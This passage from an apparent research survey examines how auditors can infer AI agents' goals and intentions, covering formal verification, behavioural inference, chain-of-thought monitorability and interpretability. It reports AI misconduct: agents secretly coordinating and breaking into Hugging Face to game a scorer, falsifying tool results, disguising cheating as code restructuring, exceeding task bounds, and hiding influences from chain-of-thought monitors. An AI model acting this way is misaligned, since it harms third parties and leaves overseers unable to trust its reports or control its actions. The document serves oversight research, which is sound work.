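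| 3b. The agent intends none of the bad effects | Intention | It finds no proof that the agent intends one |
| 4. The harm is not a means to the good | None | It removes whatever the harm involves and checks whether the good still happens |
| 5. The agent would rather not have to act | Preference | Not formalised |

One of their test cases is a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for two people who can't move out of the way. The agent can turn a switch that sends the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. The prover works through the conditions as follows:

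1. From the 39 formulas that describe the case, it can't derive a ban on turning the switch.
2. Each death has a value of −1. Turning the switch avoids two deaths and causes one, so the net benefit is 1 if each death counts once. The threshold is 0.5. Simulating the switch takes 1.116 seconds.
3. The description includes an obligation to save the two people, which the agent knows about. A rule of the logic turns this obligation into an intention, so the prover derives that the agent intends to save them. It can't derive that the agent intends the third person's death.
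4. If the third person were absent, the trolley would still leave the first track and the two people would still survive. The death is therefore a side effect. This check takes 0.49 seconds.

The action meets all the conditions that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised. In their other case, there is no switch, and the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front of it. The push also meets the first three conditions, but the death is a means of stopping the trolley, because nothing would stop it without the third person. The prover therefore rejects the push, after another 0.055 seconds.

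These verdicts match what most people say about such cases, but the test for means is crude. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that it gives unintuitive results when the harm and the good involve the same object. For example, if a drug cures a patient and also gives the patient a rash, the test would count the rash as a means to the cure, because there would be no cure without the patient.

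Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wrote down an obligation, and the logic assumes that an agent intends to do what it knows it must, so the prover did not discover what the agent intended. Condition 3b also treats the agent as not intending harm when there is no proof that it does. If the agent wanted the third person dead but nobody had put this in the description, the prover would still approve the switch.

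A later version, presented in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019), relies even more on the agent's state of mind. It requires the agent to believe that the action is permissible and that its benefits are large enough. It also permits self-sacrifice by allowing harm as a means if the agent knows that only it will be harmed. Govindarajulu and colleagues had not yet proved their prover's algorithm sound, so its results offer less assurance than a proof in Isabelle.

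### An intention that somebody can read

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use an example to explain why the prover needs the intention as an input. Two self-driving cars assign the same values to outcomes and have the same actions available, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Each car has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. The car that intends to kill dogs violates the doctrine and the other complies, although their logs could be identical.

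A verifier can't infer an agent's intentions just from the values the agent assigns to outcomes. Most people would value winning a million dollars, but few intend to win it, because they don't expect to succeed. The verifier therefore needs separate access to the agent's intentions and to the prohibitions that apply to it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use the term "gray box" for a system that provides both. A planning program given an explicit goal comes close to being a gray box, since anyone can look up the goal.

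They consider it impossible to verify a complete black box in this way. We could ask it what it intends, but we would have to rely on its honesty.

In a BDI program, "the agent intends f" (I f) is true by definition when f is in the list of goals and the agent has selected a plan for it. A trained neural network has no such list. It consists of numbers that training has adjusted, and its design doesn't mark any of them as a goal, so AJPF would have nothing to read when it evaluated I f.

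### A BDI layer over a learned component

One response is to use a trained model for the work it does well and leave the decisions to a BDI program. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes letting a generative model suggest beliefs and draft plans, while explicit rules decide whether the agent adopts them. A filter checks each goal before it becomes an intention, for instance by asking a person to approve it, and a monitor checks whether a plan's conditions still hold. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) likewise gives a robot's high-level decisions to a BDI agent, partly because AJPF can verify the agent's code before the robot runs it.

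Writing the agent's goals in its program can restore part of the guarantee. Suppose a language model reads the hospital's messages and reports whether P has consented, and a BDI program decides whether to send the record. A verifier can treat the model as an unreliable sensor and have AJPF try both answers at every step. If the proof succeeds, the agent sends the record on the basis of consent only when it believes P has consented. This holds however badly the language model performs, provided the model can affect the program only through its answer.

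But the proof doesn't establish that the belief is true. If the model mistakes "I'll think about it" for consent, the agent will send the record without breaking the verified rule. Izzo and colleagues would replace certainty with a probability by including the chance of each perception in the formal model they check. Their method assumes that these chances are known, but an error rate measured on ordinary messages might not hold for an email written to fool the model.

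The guarantee weakens further as the learned component takes over more of the program:

- **Guards.** *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which beliefs and plans are in ordinary language. A trained model judges whether a plan's condition follows from the agent's beliefs. A model checker could try both answers here too, but it couldn't show that the agent uses a plan only when its condition is really met.
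- **Plans.** AJPF checks the plans that exist when it runs. If a language model writes a new one during the task, the earlier proof doesn't cover it, and another check may take hours. Dennis and colleagues leave guarantees for agents that learn new plans largely to future work.
- **Actions.** A verified plan may contain the step "write to the clinician". If a language model writes the message, the proof covers the decision to write but not the content, which could include P's whole record.
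- **Goals.** If the model also proposes goals, the list of intentions contains whatever the model put there. It could propose "treat P" because a second opinion would help, or because training has taught it that requests with this goal get through.

In the last case, AJPF would correctly report that the agent intends to treat P, and a filter could confirm that "treat P" is a permitted goal, but neither would show why the model proposed that goal. The intention is then another label, like the "purpose: treatment" that the hospital's agent attached to its message.

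## What does behaviour reveal about the goals of a learned agent?

A trained neural network has no list of goals an auditor can read, so the auditor has to infer the goal from the agent's actions. Tschantz and colleagues do this by assuming the agent plans optimally for one known purpose. But a learned agent may plan badly, and training may have given it a purpose nobody has thought of.

For example, if the hospital's agent sends P's record to a clinician whose opinion can no longer change anything, the agent may have been trying to treat P and misjudged the case.

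### Separating goals from errors

Working out what an agent wants from what it does is known as inverse reinforcement learning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem for people, whose choices are often biased, but their main construction works for any agent. They split the agent into two parts:

- The reward function R gives a value to each action in each state. It represents what the agent wants.
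- The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, which is a choice of action for every state. It contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes.

A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing.

Take a single state in which a clinician asks for a record and the agent can either send it or withhold it. The agent always sends it. Three very different pairs explain this:

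| Pair | Reward for sending | Reward for withholding | How the planner chooses | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | It sends the record whatever the rewards are | Send |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Send |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Send |

The greedy agent always acts on its preferences, the anti-greedy agent always acts against them, and the indifferent agent has none. The same construction works for a policy with any number of states, by giving a reward of 1 (or −1 for the anti-greedy agent) to whatever the policy does in each state. Any reward function can also be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always returns the observed policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal.

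These explanations seem contrived, so we might hope to exclude them by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes out a description of something. They show that this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that explains the policy also contains it, since applying p to R gives π. A program that writes out the pair needs only a short extra instruction to write out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
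2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three pairs above. All three are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.
3. Suppose a sensible pair describes an agent that wants to treat patients and sometimes misjudges a case. Reversing the sign of every reward, and having the planner reverse it back, gives the same policy. The new pair is barely longer, but it describes an agent with the opposite goal.

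The argument assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the contrived ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Their evidence comes from human psychology, such as irrelevant numbers changing what people will pay for chocolate or wine, and may not apply to software. An agent that plans perfectly for a simple goal has a short, sensible explanation. But its policy is also simple, and so are the three contrived pairs, so a preference for simplicity would at best rank all four pairs equally.

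People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about likely goals and reasonable behaviour, which observation can't supply. Tschantz and colleagues make a strong assumption of this kind by treating the agent as a perfect planner. A common weaker assumption is that the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones and that its errors are random. An auditor who assumes this can allow for occasional errors but will mistake a repeated error for a preference. If the hospital's agent always misreads a certain kind of request and sends the record, the auditor would infer that it wants to send such records.

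### Predicting what the agent will do next

The three pairs agree about every state that the policy covers, so an auditor who only wants to predict the agent there doesn't need to choose between them. The choice matters in new situations. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how far past behaviour determines an agent's choices in such situations. They start from much more favourable assumptions:

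- The agent behaves as if it had a model of how its actions affect the world.
- It takes the action with the highest expected utility according to that model.
- Its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where it was observed. They call this grounding.
- The observer has data on the effects of every decision and knows what the agent is trying to maximise.

The observer still doesn't know what the agent's model predicts for situations outside that environment.

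Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient:

| Type | Healthy blood pressure | A works | B works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | No | No | No |

The observer can't see a patient's type, only how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Treatment A works for three types of patient and treatment B for two, so the AI prefers A. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that gives them all healthy blood pressure.

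Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the past data equally well. In one, treatment A would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment B for 20%. In the other, A would work for 40% and B for 80%. An AI with the first model would choose A and an AI with the second would choose B, but their past behaviour would be identical.

The observer can still put limits on the agent's preference. Types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients, already had healthy blood pressure, so the second drug changes nothing for them. A works for both types and B for only one, which puts A ahead by 20 percentage points across all patients. For the other 60%, the agent might expect A to work for everyone and B for no one, or the reverse. The advantage it expects from A therefore lies between 20 − 60 = −40 points and 20 + 60 = 80 points. This range includes both negative and positive values, so the observer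 can't rule out either choice.

In this simple case, with one observed environment and no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out B only if:

A's lead in familiar cases > the share of unfamiliar cases

No prediction is possible here, because A's lead is 0.2 of all past cases and the cases unlike the new ones make up 0.6. A's lead can't be larger than the share of familiar cases, so a prediction is possible only if more than half of the past cases were like the new ones. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range, and so can knowing which factors influence which.

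The range gets wider when the assumptions are relaxed. The table gives the agent's lowest possible expected advantage for each treatment over the other. A value above zero would allow a prediction:

| What the observer assumes | A over B | B over A |
|---|---|---|
| All four assumptions hold | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The agent's model may be slightly wrong about the observed environment (by up to 0.1 on a standard measure) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
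| The agent has its own measure of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure shows success | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Something about blood pressure will change, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The third row matters most for a learned agent, because training may produce a goal that resembles the intended one without matching it. If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, any preference in the new situation is consistent with the agent's past behaviour.

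Suppose the hospital's agent has completed 1,000 runs without a breach. If future requests come from the same mix and nobody changes the agent, this is good evidence of future compliance. An agent that broke the rules in 0.3% of independent runs would have about a 5% chance of producing such a record. But if a drug company starts paying for referrals, or the hospital stops its audits, the agent faces a situation that the log doesn't cover. A clean log also doesn't meet one of the assumptions above, because it contains no data on what happens when the agent does something forbidden.

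These worst-case results show that an observer can't rule out a choice, not that the agent is likely to make it. Many of the models that fit a log would be bizarre, and an auditor with good reasons to dismiss them could predict more, but those reasons would have to come from outside the log.

Bellot and colleagues also show that an agent's behaviour can't reveal whether it believes its decisions are fair, meaning that the outcome would be just as good if the person belonged to another group. The earlier rule about job applicants avoids this problem because it concerns only what the agent does.

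### Measuring intention towards an outcome

An auditor can also ask a narrower question, which is whether the agent acted as it would have if it had been trying to bring about a particular outcome. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, developed a measure of this for investigating accidents. They describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, but replace the reward with a set of states that represent the outcome, such as a collision. The measure uses three probabilities:

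- P_max is the chance of the outcome if the agent does everything it can to bring it about.
- P_min is the chance if the agent does everything it can to avoid it.
- P_agent is the chance under the agent's actual policy.

From these they calculate:

agency = P_max − P_min

intention quotient = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. The quotient is 1 if the agent made the outcome as likely as possible and 0 if it made it as unlikely as possible. The auditor needs the agent's software as well as the log, because P_agent depends on what the agent would have done in states it never reached.

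*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, gives three reasons why an agent that intends an outcome may still fall short of the best plan for it. Its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in a slightly inaccurate model of the world. The thesis therefore treats a quotient close to 1 as evidence of intention, whereas Tschantz and colleagues, in their audit, treat any shortfall as a sign of another purpose.

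A probabilistic model checker, which calculates the chance that a system reaches a given state, can find all three values. Both works use the example of a car that hits a pedestrian. Here is a small version with invented numbers:

| State | Action | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Kerb: the pedestrian is waiting | Slow down | No collision |
| Kerb: the pedestrian is waiting | Keep speed | The pedestrian steps out with probability 0.5; otherwise there is no collision |
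| Road: the pedestrian is in front of the car | Brake | A collision with probability 0.4 |
| Road: the pedestrian is in front of the car | Keep speed | A collision with probability 0.9 |

The checker works backwards from the collision. In the road state, P_max is 0.9 and P_min is 0.4, so the agency is 0.5. In the kerb state, keeping speed both times makes a collision most likely, which gives a P_max of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Slowing down at once reduces the probability to 0, so P_min is 0 and the agency is 0.45.

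Suppose two cars each hit a pedestrian. One never slows down, while the other keeps its speed at the kerb but brakes when the pedestrian steps out. For the car that brakes late, P_agent at the kerb is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

| Car | Quotient at the kerb | Quotient on the road | Quotient for the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slows down | 0.45 / 0.45 = 1 | (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 1 | 1 |
| Brakes late | 0.2 / 0.45 = 0.44 | (0.4 − 0.4) / 0.5 = 0 | 0.21 |

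The last column is an average weighted by agency, so states where the car had more influence count for more. The auditor also sets thresholds, such as treating a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. If the quotient falls in between, or the average agency is too low, the auditor tests the software on variations of the accident. Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest asking what would have happened if the car had been going more slowly, if the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or if the road conditions had been different. They report that the method could distinguish "intentional" from "accidental" collisions in a case study with several driving agents.

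A quotient of 1 doesn't prove that the first car was trying to hit anyone. A car with a broken camera would behave the same way in this example, and so would one whose only goal was to arrive quickly. This is again the problem of separating goals from errors, so Cano Córdoba claims to find only evidence of intention. Changing the scenario in a well-chosen way can help. If the pedestrian stands to one side, only a car that is trying to hit them has a reason to swerve towards them. But the auditor has to think of that variation, and the software has to behave in the test as it would on the road.

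The result also depends on which alternatives the auditor considers reasonable. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude cars that drive unreasonably slowly, such as one that stops when nobody is nearby. If the auditor also decided that a car need not slow down for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, P_min in that situation would rise from 0 to 0.2. The quotient of the car that brakes late would then fall from 0.21 to 0, even though its behaviour had not changed.

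### An experiment with known motives

None of these methods has been checked here against agents whose motives are known. Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, created such agents by assigning the motives themselves. They had Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, play characters in a text-based dungeon game. The instructions gave each character one of four motives:

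- **Wealth:** collect anything valuable, whatever the risk.
- **Safety:** stay safe and look for protective items.
- **Wanderlust:** explore as much as possible.
- **Speed:** finish in as few turns as possible.

Each character also had one of nine belief systems from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. These combine a moral stance (good, neutral or evil) with an attitude to rules (lawful, neutral or chaotic). The four motives and nine belief systems made 36 profiles.

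The characters moved through a grid of 100 rooms towards an exit. In some rooms they found an object to take or leave. A golden idol, for example, is valuable but heavy, so it attracts a character who wants wealth and puts off one who wants speed. In most rooms they faced a moral choice, such as whether to help a corrupt officer. They asked a question about the room before acting.

The final version of the experiment produced 17,400 games. Starace and Soule removed early trial games and those with too little activity, leaving 10,338 games with 1,200,834 recorded steps. They trained neural networks on 70% of these games to identify each character's profile, used 15% to choose between versions of the networks, and tested the result on the remaining 1,559 games.

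| | Motive | Belief system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 11.1% |
| Best accuracy | 98–100% | 34.0% |
| Share of the available information recovered | 97% | 16.3% |

The last row adjusts for the number of possible answers by measuring the share of the initial uncertainty about the character that the network's answer removes. The gap is therefore not just a result of having nine options instead of four.

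Starace and Soule explain the gap by how directly each trait affects behaviour. A character who wants wealth keeps taking valuable things, whereas one who helps a stranger may do so out of compassion, because the rules require it, or to keep a balance between good and evil. Cruel acts have fewer innocent explanations, and the network recognised chaotic evil characters most often, in 59.4% of cases. But it recognised neutral evil characters in only 28.0% of cases, less often than lawful good ones (35.9%).

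Some of the gap comes from the design of the game. The designers scored each possible action for how well it suited each profile, and similar belief systems sometimes got identical scores. In rooms where that happened, a character's choice could not show which of those belief systems it had.

The experiment also included only games in which the character earned at least 70% of the available points for acting in character. This makes the task easier than it would be with an agent that follows its motive inconsistently. Even in these games, it isn't clear that the assigned beliefs guided every choice. In one example, a chaotic evil character was offered power over helpless prisoners and instead reported the abuse to the authorities. This action scored 0.9 out of 1 for being in character. Starace and Soule suggest that the model's safety training often produced such behaviour.

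The networks' input included the characters' questions as well as their actions. Some questions revealed the motive, as when one character asked what a sceptre was worth. But the questions don't explain the high accuracy for motives, because an earlier network had already reached 99.7% without questions in its input. Adding them also left that network's accuracy on belief systems at 23.0%.

### From assigned motives to learned ones

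Starace and Soule conclude that observation "effectively constrains agent goals", but their own follow-up test weakens this claim. They had three other language models play the same 36 profiles and gave the games to the same networks, without any retraining:

| Model playing the characters | Motive identified | Belief system identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 100% | 34.0% |
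| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11.4% |

The networks still recognised nearly every character who wanted wealth, but only 6% to 21% of those who wanted safety. Llama 3.3-70B stayed in character as well as the others, but its questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for Llama 3.1-8B. The networks had apparently learned how one model expresses a motive. Retraining them on games played by each new model might restore accuracy, but Starace and Soule did not test this.

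The main experiment avoided the problem of separating goals from errors by settling in advance most of what an auditor would normally have to guess. The same model played every character, so the planner hardly varied, and there were only four possible goals. Accuracy dropped sharply when the planner changed.

Several of these advantages disappear when motives arise in training. Nobody has a complete list of such motives. If training had given a character a fifth motive, such as avoiding anything an observer might criticise, the network could still only have classified it as wealth, safety, wanderlust or speed. There would also be no labelled examples to learn from, because labelling a run requires already knowing the motive behind it. And the characters had no reason to hide their motives, since they were instructed to stay true to their profiles, whereas an agent with a motive from training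 might act on it only when it expected nobody to check.

The experiment is a better guide when the list of purposes is short, as Tschantz and colleagues think it may be in healthcare. A hospital could have the model behind its own agent carry out tasks for each purpose, then train a network on the logs. The network could learn to recognise a purpose that regularly leads to different actions, as the wish for wealth did in the game. But it could not distinguish treating P from recruiting P for a trial when both leave the same log.

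## Can stated reasons or internal evidence supply the motive?

A monitor can check a good deal about the label "purpose: treatment" on the hospital agent's message. If labelled(t) means that the message carries the purpose t, and permitted(t) means that the policy allows that purpose, one useful rule is:

□ (send → ∃t (labelled(t) ∧ permitted(t)))

Here ∃t means "for some t". The planning audit of Tschantz and colleagues can also test whether sending the record fits a good plan for treatment, but an agent recruiting P for a drug trial could pass both checks. The chain of thought, the text in which a language model reasons before it answers or acts, might show why the agent sent the record. So might the activity inside the model while it produces that text.

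Suppose the hospital also logs the agent's chain of thought. The sentence "a second opinion could help P" would support the label, while "C pays for trial patients, and messages marked treatment get through" would contradict it. The second sentence is much stronger evidence, because an agent that is treating patients has little reason to write it, whereas one that is recruiting them could easily write the first. How much an auditor can conclude from an innocent chain of thought depends on how often chains of thought mention what actually influenced the model.

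### Tests with hints

Researchers can measure how often a model's stated reasons mention what caused its answer if they plant the cause themselves. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

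If a model mentions only 25% of the hints that influence its answers, the lack of a mention is very weak evidence that a hint had no influence. Suppose hints influence half of all answers, and the model never mentions a hint that had no influence. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the probability that the hint influenced the answer falls only from 50% to 0.375 / 0.875, or about 43%.

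*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a similar design but disputes the usual conclusion. Its hint is a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, which is picked at random from those the model had not chosen. The paper argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the hint might make a model look for arguments for answer B. If it finds a good one and writes it down, that argument may be what produces the answer. The paper also warns that searching the text for the hint can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that played no part in its reasoning.

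This defence is less useful to someone auditing a purpose. If C's payments made the hospital's agent look for a medical reason to send P's record, and it found one, its chain of thought could be faithful in this sense, but the auditor would still need to know about the payments.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier work in which other researchers test faithfulness by cutting the chain of thought short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't rely on that step. According to the review, faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so no single score for a model applies to every use. One comparison found reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only one type of hint and one set of questions.

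The design with hints would also work in the hospital. An auditor could give the agent many copies of a request and mention in half of them that C pays for trial patients. If the agent sends the record more often in that half, the payment influences the agent, whatever its chain of thought contains. The result would describe the agent's average behaviour in test cases, so it wouldn't show whether a payment made the difference for P. The auditor would also have to suspect payments before running the test.

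### How much can a monitor read?

An auditor may care less about whether a chain of thought accurately describes the model's reasoning than about whether it reveals misconduct. Researchers call the second property monitorability. *Lie to Me* cites work showing that the two can differ, because a model can seem faithful while leaving out the factor that matters.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports monitorability tests from a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model carries out a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. OpenAI then compares the monitor's answer with the known facts.

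| Type of test | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a planted change influenced the answer | The researchers add a hint |
| Process | Which steps the model took | A maths problem that only certain theorems can solve |
| Outcome | Whether the result has a measurable property | A programming task in which the model can cheat the scoring |

The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears, which equals the square of their geometric mean. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

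OpenAI compared Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor sees | Astra's monitorability compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths, with a smaller gap when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, lists the decrease among the most important facts about the release. Most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty, which left out evidence the monitor needed. In two of the test environments, the gap remained even when the two models' reasoning was equally long. In one of these, a set of health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave reasons in its chain of thought that looked independent of the change.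 However, it acknowledged the change in its final answers more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so an auditor would have learned more from the answers than from the reasoning.

In programming tasks with no legitimate solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing the rule. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the wording creates the same difficulty for an auditor as the hospital label.

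The monitor made some of the errors. In a test of whether Astra got the user's consent before certain actions, the approval sometimes came in a later message, but the monitor had access only to the chain of thought. This is a case of Ferrando's insufficient view, and better reasoning by either model would not fix it.

The comparisons above come from runs without any instruction to avoid detection. OpenAI stresses that its concerns rest largely on tests in which it gave Astra that instruction, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Separately, controllability measures how well a model can shape its own chain of thought on request. Forkast, a news site, reports scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The better a model can do this, the less an auditor can assume that its chain of thought is a by-product of its reasoning.

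The cause is unclear. Forkast links Astra's less legible reasoning to its architecture, but OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture doesn't explain the change in controllability, and is still investigating. Several experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Gizmodo points out that a 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

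Even a belief that can be read in an agent's chain of thought may not be the reason for its action. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking tasks. In a group of runs chosen as likely to go out of bounds, Astra always considered the limits of the task in its chain of thought, and often exceeded them anyway. It also frequently considered that its surroundings might be simulated, which they were. If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly takes them to be simulated, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. The institute doesn't yet know whether this belief affected Astra's actions, and is running further experiments to find out.

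### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

Investigators of one real incident had an unusually full record from which to infer motives. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

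The investigators had two main sources:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another
- about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, with the actions and the full chain of thought

To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the run that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, and slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity.

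They inferred that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they hoped to get a passing score anyway. OpenAI's first account, as reported by The Decoder, was instead that the agents had broken in to steal solutions.

The most systematic evidence comes from the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Other AI agents read their transcripts and tagged every motive they found:

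| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

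The numbers add up to 367, so the average agent had between three and four motives. A rule such as "only for the assigned task" would be hard to apply to such a mixture of motives. The investigators also had the AI agents choose one main motive for each run. The main motive was understanding the scorer in about 60% of runs and finding solutions or records in about 30%, but the investigators warn that the two overlap. An agent could want another agent's record because it contained a solution or because it showed how the scorer had judged that agent.

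There is evidence besides the tags. Well before the attack, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct answer to any task, so stolen answers would have added little. They mistakenly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, which gave them a reason to study the scorer. One leading coordinator seemed to lose interest in the attack after its helpers found no connection between Hugging Face and the test, although its transcript ends soon afterwards.

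Some evidence suggests that the reasoning was also candid. Many agents looked for ways to alter the record of their actions, but the investigators saw no interest in altering the chain of thought. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" If the agents didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning, they had less reason to write it for an audience. The hospital's agent, by contrast, wrote its label for the system that decides whether a message may go out.

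Wijk and colleagues attach several reservations to their findings:

- **The tags.** They had no time to inspect the classification of motives in detail.
- **The readers.** The transcripts were so long that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them.
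- **The record.** At least 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that an agent had falsified. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they could have missed subtler ones.
- **The model.** An unreleased OpenAI model had supplied about 95% of the agents, and the investigators could not run it.
- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited how much of the original reasoning they could quote.

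The lack of access to the model matters especially when judging motives. The investigators could read that an agent wanted information about the scorer, but they couldn't repeat its run without a scorer to see whether it still joined the attack. In the hint experiments, researchers found this kind of evidence incomplete by comparing it with a planted cause, which the investigators didn't have. The sample also covers only one hour, so agents that started the attack or joined it later may have had other reasons.

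We can establish that the agents misbehaved without knowing their motive. A conduct rule against accessing any system other than the target server could be checked from the tool calls, and one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". In earlier tests, METR (2025) also found that models cheated even though their chains of thought showed they knew users didn't want this.

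The motive matters more for prevention. METR has proposed that investigators of serious incidents ask which motives drove the behaviour and how training and circumstances produced them. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and an impossible task pushes an agent to look for ways to cheat. Removing such tasks might help, but only if the agents attacked in order to pass them. The investigation did not cover how training had made the agents willing to go so far.

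### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing from the numbers it computes internally. It could in principle reveal a motive that appears in neither the agent's actions nor its chain of thought.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model exploited quirks it had learned these programs have, such as supposedly scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model without knowing the objective. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data all found the objective. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not.

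The successful teams searched the training data and also used sparse autoencoders, tools that split a network's activity into features that people can often interpret. The result shows that an audit of the model can find an objective that doesn't come up in conversation with it, at least when such an objective exists, but not that internal activity alone would have been enough.

If such an audit found that training had taught the hospital's agent to favour requests from trial sponsors, an auditor reading the log would have reason to doubt the label on event 3. But a model can have a general tendency without acting on it in every run, so the audit wouldn't establish why the agent sent P's record.

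A detector that reads the model's activity during each tool call could add an entry to the log itself. At event 3, for instance, it might record a score of 0.8 for "recruitment". A formula could then use the score like any other fact:

□ (send → recruitment-score < 0.5)

A monitor could easily check this rule. The formula would replace a subjective predicate with a number, and people would then dispute whether a high score means the agent is recruiting. The feature might also activate when an agent considers recruitment and rejects it, or when the patient's record mentions a drug trial. To find out how often this happens, someone would have to test the detector on runs with known motives.

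### Where would the known examples come from?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, the motive that worries researchers most. In strategic deception, an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome.

The first difficulty is that deceptive behaviour doesn't require an intention to deceive. A stick insect deceives birds by its shape. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will believe, and would play differently against someone who could see the cards. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically, and telling the cases apart requires knowing what each would have done in other circumstances.

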